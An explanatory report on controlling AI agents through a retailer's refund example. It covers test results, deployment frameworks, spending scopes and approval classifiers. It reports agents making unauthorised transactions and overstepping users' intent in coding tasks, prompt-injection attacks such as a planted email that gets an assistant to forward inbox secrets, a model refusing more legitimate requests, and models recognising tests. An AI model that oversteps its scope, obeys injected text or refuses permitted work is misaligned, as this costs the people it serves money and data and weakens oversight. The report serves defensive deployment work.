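When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a report on its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports chat and agent tests separately. The agent tests assess the model's actions as well as its final response. One set puts the model in simulated workplaces with email, browsing and sales software. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task can be completed safely.

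In these tests the rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0 per cent for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 6.8 per cent for Astra. These rates must cover only some of the tests, presumably those in which a transaction was possible, because Sol's overall rate of bad outcomes was 18.8 per cent. When the models also had a policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rates fell to 7.4 per cent for Sol and 4.3 per cent for Astra.

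Sol had looked very safe in chat. In August, OpenAI scored it 0.997 out of 1 on difficult conversations about non-violent illegal behaviour. That is compatible with its workplace result, because the chat test checks whether a model helps with something illegal, while the workplace test checks whether it oversteps during a legitimate task. The retailer is mainly worried about overstepping, which the chat score did not predict.

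Astra's results count against Li and Zhao's stronger conclusion, that developers can't make actions safe through training. OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions, and unauthorised transactions fell by more than four-fifths. The remaining 6.8 per cent is still enough to need outside controls. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which it made deliberately hard, so they don't estimate error rates in ordinary use. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in a test may still be unreliable elsewhere, and that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

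Agent safety does not always improve with newer models either. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model did about as well as Sonnet 4.6 on harmful requests in general but improved as an agent, especially against prompt injection. In Claude Code, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. Chat and agent results can therefore change independently between versions, so a deployer should ask for both.

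### What to retest when A becomes C

The manager can still rely on Deployment A's check that the written refund policy is correct, because that check doesn't depend on the model. The manager has to test almost everything else covered by Deployment A's approval again, in the system that will go live.

1. Run C with its real instructions and tools, connected to a copy of the payment system that can't move money.
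2. Score the refund requests that reach the payment software, then compare each one with the reply the customer would see.
3. Include refunds that C should pay. Otherwise, a system that refuses everyone will pass.
4. Run the tests with the payment limits off, to find out how often the model requests a wrong refund, and again with them on, to check that they stop it.
5. Ask A's old questions about the policy again, because C also reads order records.

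The last step is useful because the way a model receives text may affect how harmful its answers are. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), an earlier paper by Nawal and colleagues, eight of nine models gave answers that were more harmful on average when they fetched a web page with a tool than when the same text was already in the prompt. The differences were small, at most about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and one of the eight could easily have been due to chance. The pages also had little in common with order records, so the result may not apply to them. Still, A's questions already exist, so asking them again takes little extra work.

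Detecting rare failures takes many test cases. Suppose the retailer runs 300 requests, and C never pays a refund that its own reply declines. If C made such payments in 1 per cent of cases, it would still pass this test about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At 1,000 decisions a day, that would be ten such payments and $600 a day, on top of the errors the retailer already expects. To rule out one such payment a day with the same confidence, the retailer would need about 3,000 requests without a failure. Running the tests need not be expensive, as Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in fees for all their runs. Writing realistic cases and deciding the right answer to each will take the retailer much longer than running them.

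The retailer should repeat the tests whenever someone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or their permissions. Even a good result from testing the model as an agent may no longer hold once it has a new tool. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If the retailer later gives C a browser to check courier websites, its tests of the payment tool won't cover the risk of prompt injection through the browser.

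## How industry and government frameworks draw the line

Before running those tests, the retailer's manager might look for published guidance on the controls that Deployment C needs. Much of it applies to a category, such as "assistant", "agent" or "Scope 3", so she first has to work out which category C belongs to. Nearly everyone would call C an agent, because it pays refunds by itself. Deployment B, which drafts refunds for a clerk, is harder to place, because frameworks classify such systems differently. Their criteria include who acts on the output, who chooses the next step, and whether a person approved a particular change.

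### Two government schemes that separate assistants from agents

The US standards institute NIST is preparing separate security guidance for assistants and agents. It plans to adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, through "control overlays". An overlay selects the controls that suit one kind of system, modifies them or adds advice, and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to change a key. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes five overlays. Three cover an "Assistant/Large Language Model", a single agent, and several agents working together. The other two cover predictive AI and the developers of AI systems.

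NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes generative AI as creating new content in response to a user's prompts, and agents as making decisions and taking actions with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. Deployment A fits the description of generative AI, and C fits that of an agent. B takes actions when it looks up orders and writes to a queue, but a clerk supervises every payment, which is more than limited supervision.

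The retailer can't use the overlays for assistants or agents yet. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026, but its project page lists no draft for the other use cases. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Only the wording of the five use cases changed. NIST did not alter its older documents, so anyone searching for the project's documents needs both names.

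In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies issued guidance that separates content made for people to use or act on from systems that act themselves. The guidance also lists four traits that distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems: agents accomplish objectives that nobody has fully specified, act autonomously, pursue goals and make long-term plans. One of its example goals is to minimise a server's downtime, which leaves the agent to work out the steps. By these traits, C is a modest agent because its task is narrow and it plans only a few steps ahead.

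The agencies advise organisations to use any system that counts as an agent only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give it broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would rule out C, which handles payments and customers' home addresses, and many of the agents that companies already use. The agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. For example, a retailer may not need a model to judge $5 claims if judging them costs more than paying them all.

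The agencies list five classes of risk that agents add or worsen, including excessive privileges and unclear accountability. They still want organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because agents are software running on networks and face many of the same threats as other software.

### Singapore's two scales

Singapore's IMDA places systems on two scales and does not fix a point at which an assistant becomes an agent. The scales are action-space, which depends on the agent's tools and permissions, and autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how far people are involved. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgment. IMDA lists four levels of human involvement, adapted from the five levels of Feng and colleagues: a person may have to approve every action, only significant steps, or only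 critical steps and failures, or may just observe. Version 1.5 of the framework, published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA illustrates the two scales with a software engineering agent. An agent with a small action-space and little autonomy can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read one. One that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change anything, has more autonomy over a similarly small action-space. An agent that can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure, has a large action-space and little autonomy. An agent at the high end of both scales browses, writes code, tests it and releases it by itself.

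Using two scales can distinguish systems that would look alike on one. The kitchen agent has a large action-space and little autonomy, while the voucher agent has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. But IMDA also calls the action-space "authority", which hides the difference between what a system can do and what it is allowed to do.

IMDA lists factors that affect the impact and likelihood of a failure, for use in judging whether a task is suitable for an agent. They apply to Deployment C as follows.

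| Factor | What it affects | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error in the domain | Impact | Low, since a mistake costs money at once |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | It reads names, addresses and payment records |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | It sends requests to a payment provider and reads text from strangers |
| Scope of actions | Impact | It can write as well as read, though with few tools |
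| Reversibility | Impact | The retailer may not get a payment back |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | It decides each refund itself, within a written policy |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | There are few steps, but it must judge claims of damage |
| Reliance on an outside supplier | Likelihood | The retailer can't inspect how the supplier runs the model |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Low, until it starts booking collections through a courier's agent |

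IMDA added supplier reliance and system complexity in version 1.5. Both of its lists include external systems, but for different reasons. One reason is that an agent with access to them may leak data or overload them with requests, and the other is that text from outside may carry a prompt injection. The access corresponds to the outward channel in Willison's account of data theft, and the outside text corresponds to the untrusted content.

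Replacing C with B would reduce the risk from scope, reversibility and autonomy, because a clerk can discard a bad draft. The records would be just as sensitive, and the messages would still come from customers. A retailer that switched only because B is "not really an agent" could overlook both risks.

IMDA gives no weights or total score, so two people could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same table. It also warns that some tasks suit a fixed workflow better than an agent. This advice is useful because a company that has already bought an agent may ask only how to make it safe, rather than whether to use it.

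### How AI companies define an agent

IBM distinguishes assistants from agents mainly by initiative. Hu and colleagues compare the two to a film star's assistant, who books dinner on request, and a film star's agent, who looks for opportunities without being asked. Deployment C partly fits both descriptions. Like the assistant, it starts work only when a customer writes, but it then looks up the order and pays without further instructions.

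Users can tell what to expect from a product by how much initiative it takes, but initiative is a poor guide to possible losses, since C can lose $1,200 a day while doing nothing unprompted. Initiative is also easy to advertise. A vendor could call a chatbot proactive because it sends reminders, which would be a small example of what Gartner calls agent washing. Hu and colleagues guard against some of this by adding that a model that can call tools is an agent only if it also decides which tools to use and when.

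Anthropic calls both workflows and agents "agentic systems" and separates them mainly by whether the model controls the plan. The distinction isn't always clear in practice. In one of the five patterns that Schluntz and Zhang class as workflows, a central model breaks a task into parts and hands them to other models. The developer can't predict what the parts will be, so the model already controls much of the plan.

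Schluntz and Zhang distinguished workflows from agents to help developers choose a design. Workflows are more predictable, while agents are more flexible but cost more. Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to start with the simplest design that works, which may be a single call to a model. This is sensible engineering advice, but the distinction doesn't classify systems by how they can affect other people, since a workflow and an agent can have the same payment tool.

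OpenAI has published two definitions of an agent that classify some systems differently. *A practical guide to building agents* requires the model to control how the workflow runs. This excludes simple chatbots, programs that produce a single response, and sentiment classifiers. It would also exclude a refund workflow in which a model sorts complaints and a fixed rule then issues the refunds. *Building agents*, a training course, requires only instructions, guardrails and tools to act for the user. It says a system that answers questions isn't really an agent, but one that connects to other systems and takes action on a user's input is. The refund workflow qualifies under this definition.

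Both documents also use "agent" more loosely than they define it. The guide's first code example is a "weather agent" whose only tool looks up the weather. The course's examples include a support agent whose suggestions a person accepts or rejects, so OpenAI would presumably call Deployment B an agent as well.

The guide's advice on tools is more useful to a deployer than either definition. OpenAI recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk by whether it can write data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Software can then pause for extra checks before calling a risky tool. The retailer would rate the order lookup low and the refund tool high, whether it called the product an assistant or an agent.

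### AWS's four scopes

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, turns similar considerations into four classes. AWS uses "agency" for the actions a system is able and permitted to take, and "autonomy" for how far it decides and acts without a person. It explains the classes with an agent that arranges meetings:

1. In Scope 1 (no agency), the agent finds times when two colleagues are free, and the user books the meeting.
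2. In Scope 2 (prescribed agency), it suggests a time and asks permission to send the invitation.
3. In Scope 3 (supervised agency), the user asks for a meeting and the agent books the best time without asking again.
4. In Scope 4 (full agency), it learns from the summary of an earlier meeting that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the session without a request from anyone.

Deployments A, B and C fit Scopes 1, 2 and 3 respectively. AWS attaches more controls to each higher scope. In Scope 2, for example, the deployer should verify the identity of the people who approve actions and keep a record of their decisions. In Scope 3, the agent should also authenticate itself to other systems. In Scope 4, software should also monitor the agent's behaviour continuously and contain the agent automatically if necessary.

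AWS notes that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. But the four scopes in its matrix increase both together, from none to limited to high to full, so such an agent fits no scope properly. The kitchen agent would fall in Scope 2 because a manager approves each refund, and the voucher agent in Scope 3 because nobody approves its vouchers. As with the five levels of autonomy, the system that can cause the smaller loss would get the heavier controls.

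A later AWS post, *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, offers a simpler test. A system belongs in Scope 3 or higher if it can take any action that changes the state of a system without a person approving that specific action. This test handles one of the awkward cases well. If the retailer sets B to pay any refund that the clerk hasn't rejected within 24 hours, B moves up to Scope 3, even though the clerk can still reject refunds in the queue.

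The test has two weaknesses when applied to the refund desk. First, B changes the clerk's queue whenever it adds a draft, and nobody approves that change, so a strict reading would put even the ordinary version of B in Scope 3. AWS can't intend this, because it describes Scope 2 systems as preparing changes for approval. A deployer therefore has to decide which changes count. Second, the test requires only that a person approve each action, so it is met whether the clerk is careful or hurried.

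AWS is less clear about which controls Scope 1 needs. Its original matrix recommends monitoring for unusual behaviour, validating the input at each step, and preventing prompt injection from breaking the fixed workflow. Another AWS post says that a system that responds but takes no action needs only the deployer's existing computing, access and network controls. Given EchoLeak, the matrix's longer list looks safer for any system that reads private data.

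### Excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, doesn't try to decide which products are agents. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when its model produces an unexpected or manipulated output, whatever caused the model to go wrong. It gives three root causes:

- Excessive functionality means that the system has tools or functions its task doesn't need.
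- Excessive permissions means that the tools have more access than the task needs.
- Excessive autonomy means that the system takes high-impact actions without independent verification or approval.

In OWASP's example, a personal assistant needs to summarise incoming email, but the tool its developer chose can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a tool that only reads mail, by logging in with read-only permission, or by having the user review each message and press "send". OWASP says that limiting the rate of sending would only reduce the damage.

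The criterion depends on the task, so it applies to both assistants and agents. If B's order lookup uses a clerk's login that can also change orders, B has excessive permissions even though a person approves every refund. C's task requires a payment tool, so C may have one, but not one that can pay suppliers. A deployer has to state the task precisely to apply the criterion, because if the retailer describes C's task as "resolve customer complaints", it can justify almost any tool.

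OWASP covers unsafe handling of a model's output in a separate entry from excessive agency, and EchoLeak fits better there. A deployer that checks only for excessive agency could therefore miss a flaw like EchoLeak.

Excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of the list, up from sixth in 2025, according to SC Media. The security company Akamai describes the 2026 entry using the same three excesses, so a team that based its review on the 2025 version probably doesn't need to start again.

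### Guidance that treats assistants as agents

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre defines "AI assistants and AI agents" together, as systems that go beyond chat and can plan tasks, use tools, read data, keep memory and take actions. It recommends one set of controls for both, including approval for high-impact actions and least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

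This approach protects a manager who buys an "assistant" that can send emails, because the same precautions apply whatever the product is called. It is less helpful for narrow products. The centre says that a product that summarises approved documents carries less risk than one with access to everything, but it leaves each organisation to decide which controls the narrower product can do without. Deployment A, which most people would call an assistant, falls outside the definition because it has no tools or memory.

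In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) count assistants as kinds of agent. Their seven types include coding assistants, knowledge assistants that answer questions, and transaction agents that can move money. They also check a system for six properties, three of which (a goal, perception and action) normally make it minimally agentic. Because a knowledge assistant may not act on its environment, their tool omits action from the check for this type, so a knowledge assistant with a goal and perception counts as an agent even if it does not act.

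Liu and colleagues have a better reason for including coding assistants. They cite a controlled study by Perry and colleagues in which developers with AI help wrote significantly less secure code while believing it was more secure. Those developers could review the AI's output before using it, but they were a poor check on it. Code also runs once someone accepts it, so an error can spread into everything built on it.

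Their risk score doesn't depend on whether a system is minimally agentic. A reviewer scores 12 dimensions from 1 to 3, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people a failure could affect. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the system in the high-risk tier, as does the highest level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale. A system whose highest score is 2 is medium risk. One that scores 1 on every dimension is low risk, though a middling level of autonomy can raise a borderline case to medium.

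Liu and colleagues also calculate an average score, with 1.5 as the threshold between low and medium risk, but it never changes the result. The average can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or 3, and any such score already moves the system out of the low tier. In effect, the worst score determines the tier, so a system with eleven scores of 1 and a single 3 is high risk even though it averages about 1.17.

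They chose this rule so that several low scores couldn't hide one serious danger. That is a reasonable aim, but the rule puts very different systems into the top tier. On the dimension for the scale of potential harm, a system scores 3 if it is "Enterprise-wide or public-facing". Deployment A explains the refund policy to the public, so it would be high risk, and so would C. The voucher agent would also be high risk because nobody approves its actions. A retailer with a limited budget for testing couldn't use the tier to decide which of the three to examine first.

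### The EU AI Act and the laboratories' frameworks

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers agents even though it has no separate category for them. Its definition of an AI system includes systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, say that the Act doesn't account for agents because it predates their spread.

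The Act sorts systems mainly by use. It bans a few practices and puts heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. An output-only system that ranks applicants can therefore be high risk, while an agent that issues refunds for kettles probably is not. The most relevant duty for customer service is to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty applies equally to Deployments A and C.

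One exception to the Act's high-risk class resembles the distinction between assisting and acting. A system in a high-risk area can be exempt if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. It loses the exemption if it profiles people. A system that materially influences a decision can still be high risk even if a person makes the final call. If the retailer used B's design to draft hiring decisions, having a manager approve each one would keep the system in AWS's Scope 2 but probably wouldn't exempt it from the Act's high-risk rules.

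The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which can serve as both assistants and agents. When the European Commission decides whether such a model poses a systemic risk, it can consider the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The rules apply to the company that supplies the model, and its duties don't change when a retailer connects the model to a payment system.

The laboratories' frontier safety frameworks also start with the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone attack computer networks. The same thresholds apply whether a customer uses the model for chat or as an agent. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework does, however, cover agentic systems that substantially extend what its models can do, as well as significant changes in how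 OpenAI deploys an existing model.

Such provisions could matter if a laboratory gave a powerful model new tools, but they won't help the retailer choose between A and C. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while C's expected loss is $36,000 a month and affects only the retailer.

### Three systems under four frameworks

The definitions disagree most about products near the boundary. The table below applies four of them to these systems:

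- A chatbot with web search can search as often as its model chooses before it answers, and it changes no records.
- A coding assistant edits files and runs tests in a programmer's project without asking before each step.
- The scripted refund workflow uses a model to sort complaints into three categories, and a fixed rule pays the "damaged" ones without approval.

| | NIST | IMDA | Anthropic | AWS |
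|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Assistant | Small action-space that reaches external systems; some autonomy | Agent, because the model decides whether to search again | Scope 1, though its searches follow no fixed path |
| Coding assistant | Single agent | Large action-space; high autonomy | Agent | Scope 3 |
| Scripted refund workflow | Probably predictive AI | Small action-space that includes payments; little autonomy | Workflow | Scope 3, though its model chooses no tools |

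All four treat coding assistants as systems that act, despite the name. IMDA gives them as its first example of how agents are changing the workplace.

Anthropic and AWS classify the chatbot differently because they give different weight to its searches. The chatbot meets Anthropic's criterion, if only in a small way, because the model directs its own process. AWS puts it in the lowest scope because its searches don't change the state of any system. Neither classification would alert a deployer to the risk of disclosing sensitive data, as happened when a manager's question about a redundancy letter sent an employee's name to a search company. IMDA's factors capture this risk better because they include both sensitive data and access to external systems.

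The frameworks differ most on the scripted workflow. NIST's examples of predictive AI include classification services and automated business decisions, and a program that sorts complaints and pays some of them fits that description. But a language model does the sorting, so a deployer could also argue for the assistant overlay. Anthropic calls it a workflow because code determines what happens after the sorting. AWS's test puts it in Scope 3 because it makes payments without anyone's approval.

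Anthropic's answer is more useful to an engineer who has to test the workflow. The workflow has three categories, so she can test all three paths, but she couldn't list every sequence of edits and commands that the coding assistant might choose. AWS's answer suits the finance director better, because a complaint wrongly sorted as "damaged" costs the retailer as much as a wrong refund by C.

These differences matter when a company writes one of the definitions into a policy. Suppose the retailer's board rules that no department may deploy an "agent" without its consent. The department that runs the scripted workflow could cite Anthropic's or OpenAI's guide and go ahead without asking. The board would do better to leave out the word and require consent for any system that can move money, change a customer's record or send data outside the company without a person approving that particular action.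 This wording would cover the workflow, and also the chatbot if its searches go to another company.

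## Approving the scope of action in advance

A board that must consent before a system can move money has to decide what its approval covers. It can approve a scope, meaning the actions, data, amounts and time within which the system may act. Anything outside that scope then needs a new decision from a person. If the board instead approves "the refund agent", it approves everything the agent's tools can do, including a refund on a $900 cooker.

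### The fields of a scope

A scope is easiest to check if the deployer writes it as a record with separate fields. The refunds manager could sign this one for Deployment C.

| Field | What it settles | Entry for Deployment C |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Which tool calls the system may make | Look up an order; issue one refund per order |
| Data | Which records it may read | The logged-in customer's own orders |
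| Counterparties | Whom it may pay or write to | The customer, and the card that paid for the order |
| Amounts | How much it may spend, each time and in total | $100 a refund and $70,000 a day |
| Duration | How long one task may run | Ten minutes per complaint |
| Approval checkpoints | When it must stop and wait for a person | Any refund above $100 or to a different card |
| Owner | Who answers for the scope and may change it | The refunds manager |
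| Expiry | When the approval lapses unless the owner renews it | The last day of the month |

The ten-minute duration applies to a single task, so it stops a loop that keeps retrying a failed payment. The expiry date ends the whole approval, so somebody has to look at the scope again.

The counterparty field restricts whom C can pay. It is easy to forget because a $100 limit seems to cover payments already. Without this field, a thief who can get into other customers' accounts could have C send their refunds to his own card. If C can pay only the card that bought the goods, the thief can't redirect the refunds to himself.

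IMDA describes a payroll system with a similar record. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to calculate and pay monthly salaries. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent can use and sets limits on expense claims. It also caps the bank transfer at the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs any that fall outside it. The agent receives only reference numbers in place of salary figures and bank details.

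The ceiling alone wouldn't catch an agent that overpaid one employee and underpaid another. The ceiling works fairly well for payroll because the director knows roughly what the total should be before the run starts. A refunds manager can only estimate how many customers will complain tomorrow, so her ceiling needs a wider margin.

A draft protocol on the website of the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, would require the user to cryptographically sign the scope and its time window before the agent starts. The signed record would go into a log whose entries can't be changed, which would help settle later disputes about what someone approved. At a refund desk, the manager rather than the customer would have to sign.

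### Limits in software and limits in instructions

Suppose the manager puts the $100 limit only in the model's instructions. When a customer asks for $900, the model normally declines. But if it makes a mistake, or the customer's wording misleads it, it requests $900 and the payment tool pays. If the limit is in the payment software, the software compares 900 with 100 and rejects the request, however the customer worded it, because the code that checks the limit never reads the customer's message.

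IMDA recommends limiting an agent with fixed rules in the surrounding software rather than instructions to the model, especially for riskier actions. It warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit in its instructions, and that different users tend to word such limits differently. Where possible, a deployer should also build a required sequence of steps into the workflow instead of asking the model to follow it.

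Software can also apply a limit badly. If two refund requests arrive at once, a program might check both against the daily limit before counting either toward it, and pay out more than the limit allows. To prevent this, the program has to reserve each amount against the limit before paying it. The limit also has to be stored where the agent can't change it.

Fixed rules can't enforce every condition. Software can check that the customer attached a photograph, but not that it shows a real crack, so the manager must leave "damaged goods only" to a model or a clerk. IMDA accepts that a model can work better than fixed rules where a risk is hard to define, and advises more monitoring or human review wherever a limit is unreliable. The retailer's limits on amounts and recipients cap the loss when the model or clerk is wrong.

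### OpenAI's rules for its own models

OpenAI also tries to train its models to respect a scope. Its *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI added rules for agents to the document in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and the notes on later updates, up to August 2026, list no specific change to those rules.

The rules require the model and its user to agree on which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or using data), and when the model must stop and ask. The model must keep to this scope even if going beyond it would serve the user better. It can ask for a wider scope, but only the original user or developer can grant one. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, and when it expires, the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the model hands work to other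 agents, it must ensure that they follow the same scope and obey an order to stop.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The user gives dates and an area for the hotel but no budget. Before booking anything, the model proposes to book flights on 15 and 18 March, three nights near Canary Wharf, and transfers, for at most $4,000 and within 24 hours. The user can correct any of this before the model spends money.

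OpenAI suggests storing a scope as a record that the platform can check and enforce, with fields for the allowed tools, the deadline, the maximum cost, constraints on particular tools, and further details in free text. These fields cover most of the refund record above, but there is no dedicated field for an owner. They also show that OpenAI doesn't expect the model to stay within its scope without help from other software.

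Within the agreed scope, the model should still prefer reversible actions. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, it may need to make a backup or try a dry run. A dry run helps Deployment C only to a limited extent, because it can show that a refund request is filled in correctly but not that the kettle was broken.

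OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully meet the *Model Spec*, so the retailer still needs its limits in the payment software. The document also allows a product's design to set the scope, as when a user has switched on an option to apply code changes automatically, though a user who left that option on without thinking about it has agreed to very little.

### What a daily total of $70,000 protects

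If C approved every request on an ordinary day, it would pay 1,000 refunds averaging $60, or $60,000 in total. A daily limit of $70,000 leaves room for a busier day. With that limit, C would pay 1,166 of the 5,000 false claims that arrive overnight and stop at $69,960, instead of paying all of them for $300,000.

The retailer has to define "day" carefully. If the limit resets at midnight, an attack that starts at 10 p.m. can use up two days' limits and take almost $140,000. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period avoids this. The software also needs a rule for honest customers who write after the limit is reached, such as placing their requests in the staff queue.

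The limit on the total prevents almost no ordinary mistakes. C's 20 wrong refunds a day cost $1,200, and the limit is about 58 times as high. All 20 are for permitted amounts and go to permitted cards, so the software allows them. If the manager lowered the limit to $1,200 to match the expected loss, C could pay only about 20 refunds a day, right or wrong, and staff would have to handle the other 980.

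A lower limit per refund works better, but it sends more requests to staff. Suppose customers make 400 requests a day for up to $50 (averaging $30), 300 for between $50 and $75 (averaging $70), and 300 for between $75 and $100 (averaging $90), with too few above $100 to matter. Each referral takes five minutes of staff time, which costs $20 an hour. If C is equally likely to be wrong at every amount, and staff make no mistakes, three possible limits compare like this.

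| Limit per refund | Referrals per day | Staff cost per day | C's expected loss per day | Daily total, with the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | $0 | $1,200 | $70,000 |
| $75 | 300 | $500 | $660 | $38,500 |
| $50 | 600 | $1,000 | $240 | $14,000 |

On an ordinary day, the three options cost nearly the same, counting staff time and expected loss: $1,200, $1,160 and $1,240. But the worst day costs five times as much with the $100 limit as with the $50 limit. With these numbers, the retailer could greatly reduce its worst-day cost for about $40 a day, if it accepted that 600 customers would have to wait for a person.

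The result depends heavily on each referral taking five minutes. If each takes ten, the $50 limit costs $2,240 a day, or $1,040 more than the $100 limit. The manager may still think the extra $1,040 worth paying if a loss of $70,000 would endanger the business, but a large chain probably wouldn't.

### Three tiers at an IT desk

A deployer can also set different scopes for different kinds of work, as the automation company Dayos does for an agent that handles its own staff's IT requests. According to IMDA, before Dayos launched the agent, it considered how bad a mistake would be for each type of ticket, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the answers to place each type in one of three tiers.

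| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket once the employee who raised it confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between programs, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

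The third question is a useful addition to the usual two because it keeps a company from relying on a reviewer who has no time to review. Dayos also has someone audit a cross-section of Tier 1 tickets every two weeks.

Dayos describes Tier 1 as fully reversible, which seems too generous. If an impostor persuades the agent to reset an employee's password, he can read her email before anyone changes it back, and that disclosure can't be undone. The confirmation step doesn't help, since he is the person confirming, and an audit every two weeks may come far too late. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, and Dayos sells the platform it built the agent on. The shares therefore show how one vendor divided its work but don't establish that the division was safe.

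The retailer could use the same questions to combine Deployments B and C. C would pay refunds of up to $100 to the original card. For larger refunds, it would only draft a request, as B does, and only staff would change a customer's payment details. A $60 refund is hard to recover, so it wouldn't meet Dayos's description of Tier 1. The retailer would accept the limited reversibility because the $100 cap keeps each mistake small.

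### Approving each action or approving a scope

A clerk who approves a single refund can look at the order and the complaint. A manager who approves a scope decides about thousands of refunds she hasn't seen, but she has time to think, and the software applies her decision equally strictly at any hour. A deployer that uses both will prevent more errors, because a clerk can catch a wrong $60 refund that the scope allows, and the scope can stop a flood of false claims even when no clerk is working.

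Approving each action becomes less effective when people do it all day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users of the company's coding program accept 93 per cent of permission requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding that many experienced users let the program act without manual approval.

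The 93 per cent approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. In Deployment B, only 20 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong, so a clerk who caught every mistake would still approve 98 per cent. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, and treats low rates and short times as possible signs of rubber-stamping. Response times are probably more informative here, since nobody can check an order in two seconds. The retailer could also add 50 drafts that it knows to be wrong and count how many the clerk rejects, provided the payment software can't pay them.

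Step-by-step approval can also become broad advance approval without anyone planning it. In Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can last for the whole project. A programmer who approves a command on Monday may therefore have also approved it for Friday, when the files are different. IMDA reports that CodeBuddy asks again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier.

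Anthropic's automatic mode replaces most of the person's approvals with a classifier, a separate model call that judges whether an action is acceptable. Read-only tools run without a check. So do edits inside the programmer's project, because she can review and reverse them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one re-examines them. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops and asks a person.

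Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let through 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, when one user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. This is a good reason to put the scope in writing, because the classifier had to infer consent from a conversation, and a record of permitted actions would have left less to infer.

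Anthropic designed and ran these tests itself, and it sells the coding program, which is more attractive if it interrupts people less. Its post doesn't measure how many dangerous actions human approvers catch, so it can't show whether the classifier is better or worse than they are. Anthropic concedes that automatic mode may be worse for someone who reads every request carefully, and that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. For a retailer, a classifier would be most useful for judging vague conditions such as "damaged goods only", while ordinary code would still enforce the limits on money.

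### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

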